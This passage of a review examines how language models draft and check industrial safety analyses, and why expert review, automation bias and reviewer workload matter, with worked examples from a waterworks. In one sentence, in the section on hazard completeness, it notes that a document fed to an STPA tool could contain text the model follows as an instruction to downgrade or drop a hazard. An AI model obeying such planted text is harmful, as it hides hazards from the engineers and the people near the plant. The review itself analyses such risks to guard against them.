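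### Where GAINE requires people

Programs can count rows, compare runs and match text without any help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for deciding when evaluation by programs alone is good enough. Boring, Spielman and colleagues adapted it from a scheme for evaluating nuclear control rooms.

They divide a language model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it in use. In each phase an evaluator can ask whether the model was built correctly (verification), whether it works as intended (validation), and how it compares with other models or earlier versions (benchmarking). Each of these 12 combinations has an automatic method and a human one. The exercise at the waterworks is mostly validation at deployment, and repeating it on new plant sections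 each year would be monitoring.

Boring and colleagues consider people indispensable when no objective measure of correctness or completeness exists and when somebody has to certify output for a safety-critical use. They also want experts to look for plausible answers that hide a lack of knowledge, to investigate faults that appear only in some contexts, and to decide whether a model that worked for one purpose is suitable for another. If the model takes over a task from people, somebody has to test whether it does the task equally well.

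Almost every hazard analysis and safety argument meets at least two of these conditions. Under GAINE, experts must therefore evaluate the output, but GAINE gives very little detail on how they should do so. It leaves the choice of measures and the number of experts to future guidance.

The framework is more helpful about the order of work. Idaho is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors, and many of these records predate any standard way of classifying them. Experts have to sort them before a program can check their quality, because otherwise the program has no categories to check against. A plant with decades of handwritten maintenance records will have the same problem.

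Boring and colleagues also report, briefly and without figures, that automatic scores did not always agree with people's assessments in tests of MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search the NRC's public documents. A model could do well on the standard measures and still show shortcomings when people used it. This is consistent with the HAZOP results, where the worksheets closely resembled an expert's but were mostly invalid.

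They would accept a smaller set of evaluations for a minor update to a proven model. That is reasonable if the company decides what counts as minor. A supplier may call a change small because it affected few of the supplier's own tests, even though none of those tests involved chlorine.

### Models as checkers

Expert time is the most expensive part of the process, so several groups have tried using a second model as the reviewer. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance arguments, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. They used different prompts, ran each five times, and collected 960 reviews.

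The models caught some real flaws. The pump's argument included a claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of overinfusion, but no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested suitable tests. In one of its reviews, GPT-4.1 listed every label used twice in the argument. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused two claims that were both labelled G3 and reported both as unsupported, although only one lacked evidence. All four models overlooked some unfinished claims and objected to documents cited in the arguments that the researchers had not supplied.

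An assessor with experience in system assurance scored the usefulness of each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.55 when it checked the form of the argument and 2.7 when it looked for reasons why the argument might fail. This gap is roughly what one would expect, because the prompt contains the rules of form but often lacks the facts about the plant that would reveal why the argument might fail. The scores are one person's opinion, and there was no list of known flaws, so the share of flaws that the models missed is unknown.

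The models also graded the arguments, and their average grades were fairly close, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a five-point scale. But they disagreed about individual arguments. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero for nine of the 12 combinations of prompt and criterion, meaning that agreement in those cases was no better than chance. Kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement here because it treats 2 against 3 as just as much of a disagreement as 1 against 5. Even so, with agreement this low, a model's grade is a poor basis for accepting a safety argument.

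The STPA tool from Tetteh and colleagues uses ordinary code for most of its checking. They first applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the model, the checks and the engineer as controllers, and derived rules for the tool from the result. For every command in the system under analysis, the program creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. Further checks flag vague words such as "adequate", standards that are not on a reference list, and missing statements of limitations. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

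These checks are well worth copying, but they have a weakness. When DeepSeek-V3 stopped partway through eight answers, the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The audit log shows that the answers were cut off, but an engineer who reads only the table may think the model analysed those cases and found no danger, so "no answer" would be a better label.

The code's checks all count as verification in safety assurance, although the paper's title calls the analysis "self-validating". They can confirm that a safeguard has an owner and a measurable limit, but they cannot detect that the high-chlorine alarm gets its signal from the analyser that has just failed.

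As a cross-check, Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which safety principles the analyses covered, and compared its judgements with those of a keyword program. Over 270 judgements, agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.39. For the 21 principles on how to write an analysis, the program found 12 to 13 covered each time, while GPT-4o's count ranged from 5 to 21. Practising safety engineers have not scored the same analyses, so nobody knows which was more accurate. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, compared their model grader with certified engineers on a sample of answers.

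A more basic problem is that the model checking a draft may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Suppose a draft has 20 errors and the checker normally catches 80 per cent, so it should leave four. But if 15 of the errors come from something both models share, such as an outdated drawing or a common textbook misconception, the checker accepts all 15 and catches four of the other five, leaving 16 errors in the draft. The draft also now has a record of a second review, so people may trust it more than if nobody had checked it.

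Buying the second model from another supplier helps with some of this, but probably less than one might expect, because both models were trained on many of the same texts and will read the same document store. Giving the checker different information usually helps more. A checker that has to work out the vessel's limit from the inspection reports and maintenance logs, without seeing the drawing, at least has a chance of arriving at 8 bar.

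The company can measure the overlap with material it already has. The second group of experts has marked which of the model's rows are wrong, so the company can have the checker review the same rows and count how many of the errors it catches. The test should not rely on planted errors alone, because a person invented them and the checking model has no particular reason to share them. If the checker catches 18 of 20 planted errors but only 6 of 20 that the drafting model really made, the company should use the second figure. The company should also count false alarms. If the checker flags 60 correct rows while finding those six errors, an engineer has to investigate 11 rows for each real mistake.

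## Keeping expert review effective

Checking a draft with a second model still leaves many errors, so companies rely on a person to catch the rest. When a procedure names a domain expert as reviewer, the expert has to sign the draft but can do so without comparing each row with the drawings. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a paper about American agencies that draft regulations, argues that an agency has to design its processes "to ensure that oversight actually takes place".

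*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from the database of industrial AI uses held by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. One company reported that GPT-4 writes its safety documents with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As safeguards, managers analyse every document "rigorously" and the company uses the model only for low-risk tasks. The database entry gives "N/A" for how the company assures the tool. If 90 per cent of the statements are right, a document with 50 statements has about five wrong ones, and its safety depends on how many of those the managers notice.

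### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip checking when they are under mental strain.

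In the waterworks' HAZOP, a reviewer must trace two signals through the drawing to find that the high-chlorine alarm depends on the failed analyser. Late in the afternoon, with 60 rows left, she may well accept the alarm because it exists and the row reads sensibly. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This is a problem for safety analysis, where a shared sensor or a blocked pipe takes far more work to find than a misspelt valve name.

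Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or explanation one sees. If a draft rates a chlorine overdose as severity 3, the team will probably argue about 2, 3 and 4, even if it would otherwise have started at 5 because there is a dialysis clinic downstream. A colleague's draft can have the same effect, but colleagues often leave question marks where they were unsure, while a model's draft tends to be equally polished throughout. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that this fluency worsens automation bias, although the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

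Volume is a simpler problem. If a 208-page draft like Gordian's takes about 87 hours to check, a reviewer who can concentrate on such work for four hours a day needs about 22 working days. If she has only five, she can spend less than six minutes on each page, so she must leave most statements unchecked and probably won't record which ones.

Bloomfield describes being swamped with suggestions when he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims in a project report. Almost anything can be a defeater, so someone has to judge which ones matter. The models found the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but not the specific defeater. He also found the search "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace actual thinking. An engineer who has spent a day dismissing weak objections may feel that she has examined the argument thoroughly when she has not.

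The last problem, deskilling, takes years to appear. An experienced engineer may ask about the siphon from the chlorine tank because she has analysed dozens of dosing lines herself. A junior who has only corrected drafts may not learn to ask that question. The company won't notice while its experienced reviewers are still there.

Chambers and colleagues collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous survey run from August to November 2024. Generating health and safety documents was the most common specific use, accounting for about a quarter, and some companies used generative AI to help with HAZOP studies. Respondents named deskilling as a risk. Chambers and colleagues consider it particularly relevant to risk assessment, where reliance on AI for basic tasks may erode the expertise people need. The survey did not measure skills, and its volunteers, recruited mainly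 through LinkedIn, are not representative of British industry. However, many of the companies relied on human approval as a safeguard, which deskilling would weaken.

### Experiments with professionals

The most useful error-detection rate comes from primary care. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty American physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

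*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that physicians sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed the errors in a much larger share, so many of them must have edited a draft and still left the error in. A company therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the reviewer checked the draft carefully.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer catches a third of the errors, independently of the others, two reviewers catch 56 per cent and three catch 70 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because experts share blind spots and may check less carefully after seeing a colleague's signature.

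*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which training in the use of AI did not prevent physicians from being misled by its errors. The trial, run in Pakistan in mid-2025, involved 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored an average of 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

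The average understates the effect because it includes three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the score on the three cases with faulty advice was about 62 per cent. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be the lost benefit of good advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a no-AI baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

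*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested advice with citations, which is closer to the output of drafting tools for safety cases. Forty-six dermatology physicians made 736 decisions. For each one, they answered a question alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval tool running on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

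In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they did so in only 2 of 25. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so other explanations are possible, such as that physicians who already doubted their answers were more inclined to see support for CORA's. But the result is worrying for safety cases, where a citation to the old drawing seems to support a limit of 10 bar.

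Other results are more reassuring. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 cases in which a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's error. That model classifies images, and the pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, whereas reviewers of a hazard worksheet often have only documents. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they caught.

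The participants in these experiments were all health care workers, not safety engineers. A HAZOP team has several members and more time than a physician answering messages, so it may catch more errors. But a physician often learns within weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, while a safety engineer may never find out that she approved a bad row.

### Supervision as a separate task

Graydon and Lehman argue that how well engineers write safety arguments does not show how well they supervise a model. In 2025, they wrote that nobody knew how well people do this supervision. A supervisor receives a finished paragraph with evidence attached and has to think of what might be missing.

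They list 14 research questions, including whether people will still notice evidence against a claim and seek more evidence when they need it. They worry that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. Because a more accurate model could still lead to worse safety arguments if its users stopped thinking, they want experiments that study people and the model together.

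Zafar, Carella and Mata of Fraunhofer IKS used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how engineers interact with LLMs in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025). They identified risks in both the tool's behaviour and the way engineers work with it. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, and note that these measures still need to be tested in practice.

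The method fits the problem well. At the waterworks, an analyst could treat "accept this row" as a command from the reviewer. The reviewer could create a danger by accepting the alarm as a safeguard when it depends on the failed analyser, accepting the pressure limit before opening the inspection report, stopping halfway down the worksheet, or rejecting a valid hazard because it is unfamiliar. The analyst then looks for the causes of these errors, such as a screen with an "accept all" button or a deadline that leaves one minute per row. The company can remove many of these causes.

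### Countermeasures

Reviewers should write down their own answer before seeing the model's, so that they can at least notice when the two disagree. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this but still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong, so a company should also keep the original answer and require a reason for each change. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The case for the reviewer going first is stronger in hazard identification, because a hazard list must be complete, whereas a diagnosis needs one right answer.

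Reading the sources is worth the effort. CORA answered 92.9 per cent of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8 per cent otherwise. A source can still seem to support a wrong answer. To guard against this when checking a safety limit, the reviewer can cover the draft's figure, find the value in the source and write it down before comparing the two. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

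**Warnings on doubtful items.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. In a safety case, three models that read the same outdated drawing could all give its outdated figure of 10 bar a green light.

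Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, as well as providing an estimate of how many errors remain in a draft. The medical trials used deliberate errors only to measure performance, so they do not show whether planting errors improves alertness. Reviewers should not know how many planted errors to expect, or they may stop looking once they have found that number.

**Limits on pages per reviewer.** The figures above imply that one person can check about ten pages a day. A company with a 208-page draft can assign more reviewers, allow more time or generate less text. The last option is easy to forget. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that software at a New York health system had drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. Ten pages a day is only a starting point, because a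 page of pressure limits takes longer to check than a page describing the car park.

**Rotation.** Engineers who alternate between writing analyses and reviewing drafts keep practising the skill that review depends on. Moving reviewers between plants also brings a fresh perspective, but a newcomer may not know the plant's history, such as a heating failure in the pump room two winters ago. Rotating tasks within a plant and occasionally bringing in an outside reviewer is probably better. None of the experiments described here tested rotation, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

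**Protected training of juniors.** Juniors should carry out some analyses without a model and then defend them to an experienced colleague. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* offers indirect support from a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The researchers caution that the sample was small and the result needs confirmation. Together with the Pakistani trial, this suggests that a short course on AI cannot replace experience in the subject. Reviewers also need to know how models fail. Adelard expects people who operate AI systems to become "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose such failures as they emerge.

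### What careful review costs

In medicine, AI drafts can save little time once people have to edit them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might offset. *AI Consilium* cites another trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations with patients. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026) reports that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. But the researchers also found that shorter drafts are easier to edit and that a system trained on physicians' own style could save an hour or two a day, according to *Writing patient messages with AI* in Today's Hospitalist.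 These studies focus on writing time and provide little evidence about whether anyone caught the errors.

For a safety analysis, suppose a HAZOP takes 100 person-hours without a model. A team of five that only reads and corrects 200 model-written rows spends about 33. The company decides to protect the review, with these invented but plausible figures:

| Work | Person-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Team's own session on the most dangerous fifth of the plant | 20 |
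| Reading the model's rows for that fifth afterwards | 7 |
| Reading and correcting the draft for the rest | 27 |
| Preparing and scoring planted errors | 5 |
| A junior's unaided analysis, and a discussion of it | 10 |
| **Total** | **69** |

The saving falls from 67 per cent to 31 per cent. That is at the low end of the 30 to 60 per cent Iyenghar estimated for machine risk assessments, and well below the 50 per cent the Idaho analysts expected for a drafted chapter. It is still useful, but a manager who has already halved the team because of the higher figure will have no hours left for the protections. For a small, dangerous installation, where the team does its own session on everything, the model will probably save no time, though finding extra hazards may be reason enough to use it.

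### Signs that review has become a formality

Most of these signs are visible in records that a drafting tool can keep automatically. Each has an innocent explanation, so a supervisor should look further before blaming the reviewer.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers accept nearly everything | The model is very good at this task | Error rate in the last validation exercise |
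| Approval comes within minutes | The reviewer read the draft on paper or saw an earlier version | Notes, and changes since that version |
| Comments concern only wording | The content is right | Whether the reviewer also missed planted errors of substance |
| Nobody opens the cited documents | The reviewer knows them well | Whether she can say which revision is current |
| Corrections stop after the first few pages | The later pages repeat earlier material | A second check of the later pages |

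To interpret an acceptance rate, the supervisor needs to compare it with the expected error rate. If one row in ten was invalid in the validation exercise, reviewers can be expected to reject about 100 of the next 1,000 similar rows. If they reject only five, the supervisor should find out why.

A very short review time can show that a reviewer did not read the whole document. A 40-page chapter with 400 words per page takes 64 minutes to read at 250 words per minute, without checking any sources, so someone who approves it after 12 minutes can't have read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the chapter, since it may have been open on the screen while they did something else.

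Managers should avoid turning these signs into targets. A reviewer who has to reject 5 per cent of rows can find enough clumsy sentences to meet the quota, and one who has to spend an hour on each chapter can leave it open without reading it. An answer to a question about the content is harder to fake. A supervisor might pick one accepted row and ask what would happen if the analyser read low. A reviewer who has traced the signals will say that the alarm would not sound.

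## Which judgements have to stay with experts

Careful review takes many hours, so a company should reserve it for judgements where an expert adds something that a model cannot. Safety engineers often call expert validation irreplaceable, but their reasons differ a lot. Some will stop applying as models improve, some will stop applying only if the company collects more information about its plant, and some have nothing to do with how good the model is.

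### Ability, access and role

Many of the reasons for leaving a judgement to experts are current weaknesses of the models. Models misread crowded drawings, were trained on little text about rare events, and give different answers from run to run. In *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), a case study on 800 recommendations from hazard studies, generative AI struggled to sort the recommendations consistently when this required expert context. But opinions about model quality quickly become outdated, as *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* warns, and it is hard to tell which flaws will last. If a procedure requires an expert only because models read drawings badly, it should also set a date to retest the models.

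Some judgements also have to stay with experts because they depend on information that nobody has written down. Even a far more capable model would miss the siphon at the waterworks if no document recorded how high the chlorine tank stands. Similarly, operators may have learned to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, and they might mention this to a colleague who walks round the plant with them but are unlikely to put it in a report.

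The remaining reasons concern a person's role. Somebody has to decide what risk is tolerable, check the work independently of its author, and answer to the people who live near the plant. Ability alone does not qualify someone for this role, since even an excellent engineer cannot independently review her own analysis.

Ability also matters more for some judgements than for others. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed the evidence on expert estimates of accident risk. They concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only on well-understood local causes, such as how the pressure in a vessel rises when its outlet closes. They found much less reason to trust experts on how often a rare accident will happen.

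### Experts miss hazards too

Anyone who wants to keep experts in charge has to deal with their record, which is worse than many people assume.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Both teams worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, used HAZOP with checklists, and spent almost the same number of hours on the related safety tasks. Halfway through, one team had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with only 22 in common. One team had missed inadequate ventilation, and the other had missed excessive vibration.

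By the end the teams had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. That is much better, though a different auditor compared the final lists and may have matched hazards more loosely. The teams gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and in two cases one team chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the two designs explain some of the disagreement, since one used more toxic materials.

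Design differences should matter less at plants built to run the same process. Even there, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) found in *PHAs at Identical Plants* that a hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

Estimates of human error vary too. In *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) compared the predictions of nine analyst teams with the performance of four crews on an American nuclear plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method mostly differed by a factor of ten or less, but a tenfold change in the operator's error probability was enough to use up the pressure vessel's whole safety margin.

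Most methods ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but many teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task, which followed a loss of cooling water. All four crews failed it. Four crews are a small sample, but if the true failure probability were below 0.47, all four would fail less than one time in 20. The teams had visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers. The researchers suspect that some teams drew the wrong conclusions from those interviews, so access to the plant does not guarantee a correct estimate.

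Accident investigations support this view. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) uses cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, where Kaszniak worked, to describe how misapplied hazard analyses left hazards undetected or unappreciated. According to the training slides *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, the Board routinely identifies insufficient hazard analysis as a root cause.

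Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016) summarises an analysis of 68 accidents the Board had investigated. The accidents averaged five contributing issues each, and non-routine work was among the most common. Primatech's slides on the analysis (2016) list two faults in the hazard studies: they did not identify the incident, and their safeguards were too general and relied on procedures. Language models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, so they will do little to help a team that already relies on procedures to find other kinds. Investigators only study plants that had accidents, so their reports can't show what share of all hazard analyses is inadequate.

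Experts are also in short supply. The training slides list the lack of experienced team members among the reasons for using AI, and retirements make the shortage worse. A company may have to choose between a model and a tired engineer with two other studies that week.

All this is a good argument for helping experts, but a weaker one for replacing them. Graydon and Lehman point out that human error does not by itself make automation better, because the automated process makes its own errors and people still have to supervise it. The two contractors' lists suggest a more modest use for a model. At the halfway point, the larger list would have grown from 45 to 56 hazards if the team that wrote it had seen the other team's list. A model can produce such a second list cheaply, though nobody knows how many valid hazards it would add.

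### Newer models and older tests

Models have improved quickly, and most published hazard studies used older ones. The HAZOP worksheet test and the Idaho drafting trial, for example, used GPT-4o. Newer models did better in Idaho's follow-up comparison. A company that rejects every use of a model because of results from 2023 or 2024 is relying on outdated evidence.

However, there is some newer evidence, which is mixed. Wu and colleagues also had their nine recent models rate the risk of each driving situation. The ratings cover how often the situation occurs, how badly people could be hurt, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Together they determine a safety level from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

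The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Of the situations that engineers had placed in levels A to C, the models overall rated 14.9 per cent as QM, and 41.0 per cent with written-out reasoning. The models often misjudged whether the driver could avoid harm. Some of the gap may come from rating conventions that three worked examples did not convey. The test still shows that a model from 2026 can write a plausible hazard description but badly underrate the hazard.

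General benchmarks also can't show whether a model would have listed the siphon at this waterworks, because no benchmark contains a complete list of the site's hazards. A high score in mathematics or programming shows only that a model can solve problems whose answers somebody can check.

Accidents won't reveal a missed hazard quickly. A programmer whose code fails a test learns of the mistake within seconds, but a company with ten plants will wait 100 years on average to learn of a missed hazard that causes an accident once in 1,000 years at each plant.

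The lack of feedback also limits experts. Rae and Alexander argue that experience builds expertise only when people find out whether they were right. The research they review finds that when nobody knows the answer in advance, experts' risk estimates are no better than those of lay people, although experts give narrower ranges. Averaging several separate estimates helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error all the experts share. The rarity of accidents is therefore a reason to distrust both claims that models have caught up with experts and any lone expert who is sure of a number.

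### Five judgements

A safety analysis needs several kinds of judgement, and the case for keeping an expert is not equally strong for all of them.

| Judgement | Example | Why it needs a person now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The description matches the plant | The vessel's limit is 8 bar | Mostly access |
| The hazard list is complete enough | The list includes the siphon | Ability and access |
| The causal chain is physically possible | Chlorine can flow through a stopped pump | Mostly ability |
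| The evidence supports the claim | The valve and the trip fail independently | Ability, access and independence |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | One burst in 100,000 years is tolerable | Role |

### Whether the description matches the plant

A model can read a drawing, compare it with maintenance and inspection records, and list the contradictions. Its reading is improving but uneven. In *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark built on diagrams from American military service manuals, leading models located 61 to 87 per cent of the components but scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on questions that required reasoning about the diagrams.

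In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro turn two plant drawings into lists of components and connections. The best results came when one instance of the model read only the equipment tags and another, which never saw the drawing, inferred the connections from the tags, a short description of the process and general design rules.

This result is impressive, but it also shows a risk for safety analysis, because a model that infers connections from normal practice will tend to describe a typical plant rather than the actual one. At the waterworks, it might report that the high-chlorine alarm has its own analyser, as good practice suggests, when the alarm actually shares one with the controller. Zhu and colleagues also used clean drawings with consistent names, which older plants often lack.

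Even a perfect reading of the drawing would give the vessel's limit as 10 bar. Before the company could reduce the expert's role, it would have to show that its records match the plant. It could pick connections and equipment plates at random, have somebody inspect them, and count the differences from the model's description. A technician with a camera can do much of this, so the work needs a person on site but not always a domain expert.

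Undocumented practice is harder to capture. A model could interview the operators, but the company would have to show that operators tell it as much as they tell a trusted colleague. An operator who sometimes bypasses a trip to keep the plant running may be reluctant to tell a program that records every word.

### Whether the hazard list is complete enough

Models are useful here because they can do repetitive checks that people would find tedious. *Automation for HAZOP Study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) lists known weaknesses of HAZOP, including its focus on single events and designers' difficulty in seeing shortfalls in their own designs. Thirty possible failures form 435 pairs, which no team will discuss one by one. A model can go through them all and flag the few that look dangerous, though someone should check a sample of the pairs it discarded.

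A model can also apply checklists of common omissions. A 2025 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists ten, including failure to consider where a relief valve discharges. For the pressure vessel, the model's output could prompt the team to check whether anybody works near the vent. An ordinary checklist would prompt the same check, so the model should again be compared with a team that has a checklist.

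Using models also creates new ways for hazards to be missed or understated. Tetteh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and an older model to analyse the hazards of their own STPA tool. One danger in the results is that a document supplied to the tool could contain text that the model follows as an instruction, for example to downgrade a hazard or leave it out.

To justify a smaller expert team, a company would need trials on several unpublished plants of the same type. A full team and a smaller team with the model would work separately on each plant, and the smaller team would have to find at least as many of the serious hazards. The trials should include maintenance, start-up and other non-routine work, because such work often contributes to accidents.

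No trial can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Whether it is complete enough depends partly on the consequences of missing a hazard, so someone responsible for the plant has to decide when the team may stop looking.

### Whether a causal chain is physically possible

Experts have their best claim to superior knowledge here, but their role may also shrink soonest here, because physical claims can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Bloomfield describes a suitable arrangement, in which a creative model generates ideas and a simulation or formal reasoning is used to evaluate them.

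Suppose the chlorine tank's liquid surface is 6 metres above the point where the dosing line enters the main. Treating the solution as water, that height produces a pressure of about

1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 6 m ≈ 59,000 pascals, or 0.6 bar.

The main normally runs at 4 bar above atmospheric pressure, which keeps the chlorine solution out. If the pressure falls below about 0.6 bar during a repair, chlorine can flow into the main. A language model can set up this calculation, and ordinary code can carry it out.

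An engineer still has to check the assumptions that the tank has an open vent and that the stopped pump lets liquid through. The second depends on the type of pump and the state of its valves. The company would have to show that the model gets such assumptions right on a test set with both impossible chains that sound plausible and possible chains that sound absurd. After that, the engineer could review the assumptions and a sample of the calculations instead of every row.

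She should still look at every chain that the model calls impossible, because a wrong rejection removes the hazard from the analysis.

### Whether the evidence supports the claim

A model can detect that a claim rests on too few tests, and it can translate a claim into formal logic so that a program can check whether the conclusion follows. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases. The translations kept the meaning of about 87 per cent of the claims and changed or lost it in the rest. One translation dropped "internal and external" from "internal and external non-nominal conditions".

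Such an omission can make a proof misleading. If a safety case includes the claim that the trip works in normal operation and during a power cut, and the translation leaves out both conditions, the program may accept evidence from normal operation alone. Bloomfield had the model translate each formal version back into English for comparison with the original. This revealed many losses, but he warns that it can hide an error made in the first translation, because the model may turn a wrong formal claim into equally wrong but consistent English.

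Experts could do less of this work only if the model could find serious faults planted in safety cases it has never seen. It would still need documents that show the shared pipe. The reviewer must also be independent of the author, which rules out the model that helped write the argument and any model that tends to make the same mistakes.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Say the pressure vessel now meets the company's target of one burst in 100,000 years. A further trip would cost £200,000 and cut the frequency to one in a million years. If a burst would kill ten people and the plant will run for another 30 years, the trip would prevent an expected

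0.000009 per year × 30 years × 10 deaths = 0.0027 deaths,

which works out at about £74 million per death prevented. A model can do this sum, describe alternatives and find out what other plants did.

The calculation doesn't settle whether the cost is grossly disproportionate, or whether ten deaths in one accident are worse than ten separate ones. These are value judgements, and engineering knowledge gives nobody special authority to make them. Rae and Alexander similarly argue that experts should claim a role in a decision only to the extent that they have something to offer. These judgements therefore have to stay with people, but technical experts are not the only ones entitled to make them. Experts advise the managers and regulators who decide, and the people exposed to the risk have a legitimate interest in the decision.

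The decision-maker has to understand what she is accepting. Bloomfield cites FP4, a principle of British nuclear regulation under which a safety case is a way of showing that understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes ways to test it for decisions about advanced AI systems, and most of these tests would also work at a chemical plant.

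Exercises can test whether a decision-maker understands the system. In one, she explains it without notes to a colleague from another branch, then answers questions for 15 minutes. In another, a domain expert secretly prepares changes to the system, and she predicts how each would affect the hazards. She also has 90 minutes to go through the system with guide words, without automated help, and look for unrecorded doubts. A manager who approves the vessel should, for example, be able to say which claims weaken if solids start to build up in the pipework.

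Such tests could show that a model's briefing prepares a manager as well as an engineer's does, and the engineer could then spend less time on briefings. But whether the model should make the decision is a political question about who may impose risks on others, and no test result could settle it.

### The dispute over minimal human intervention

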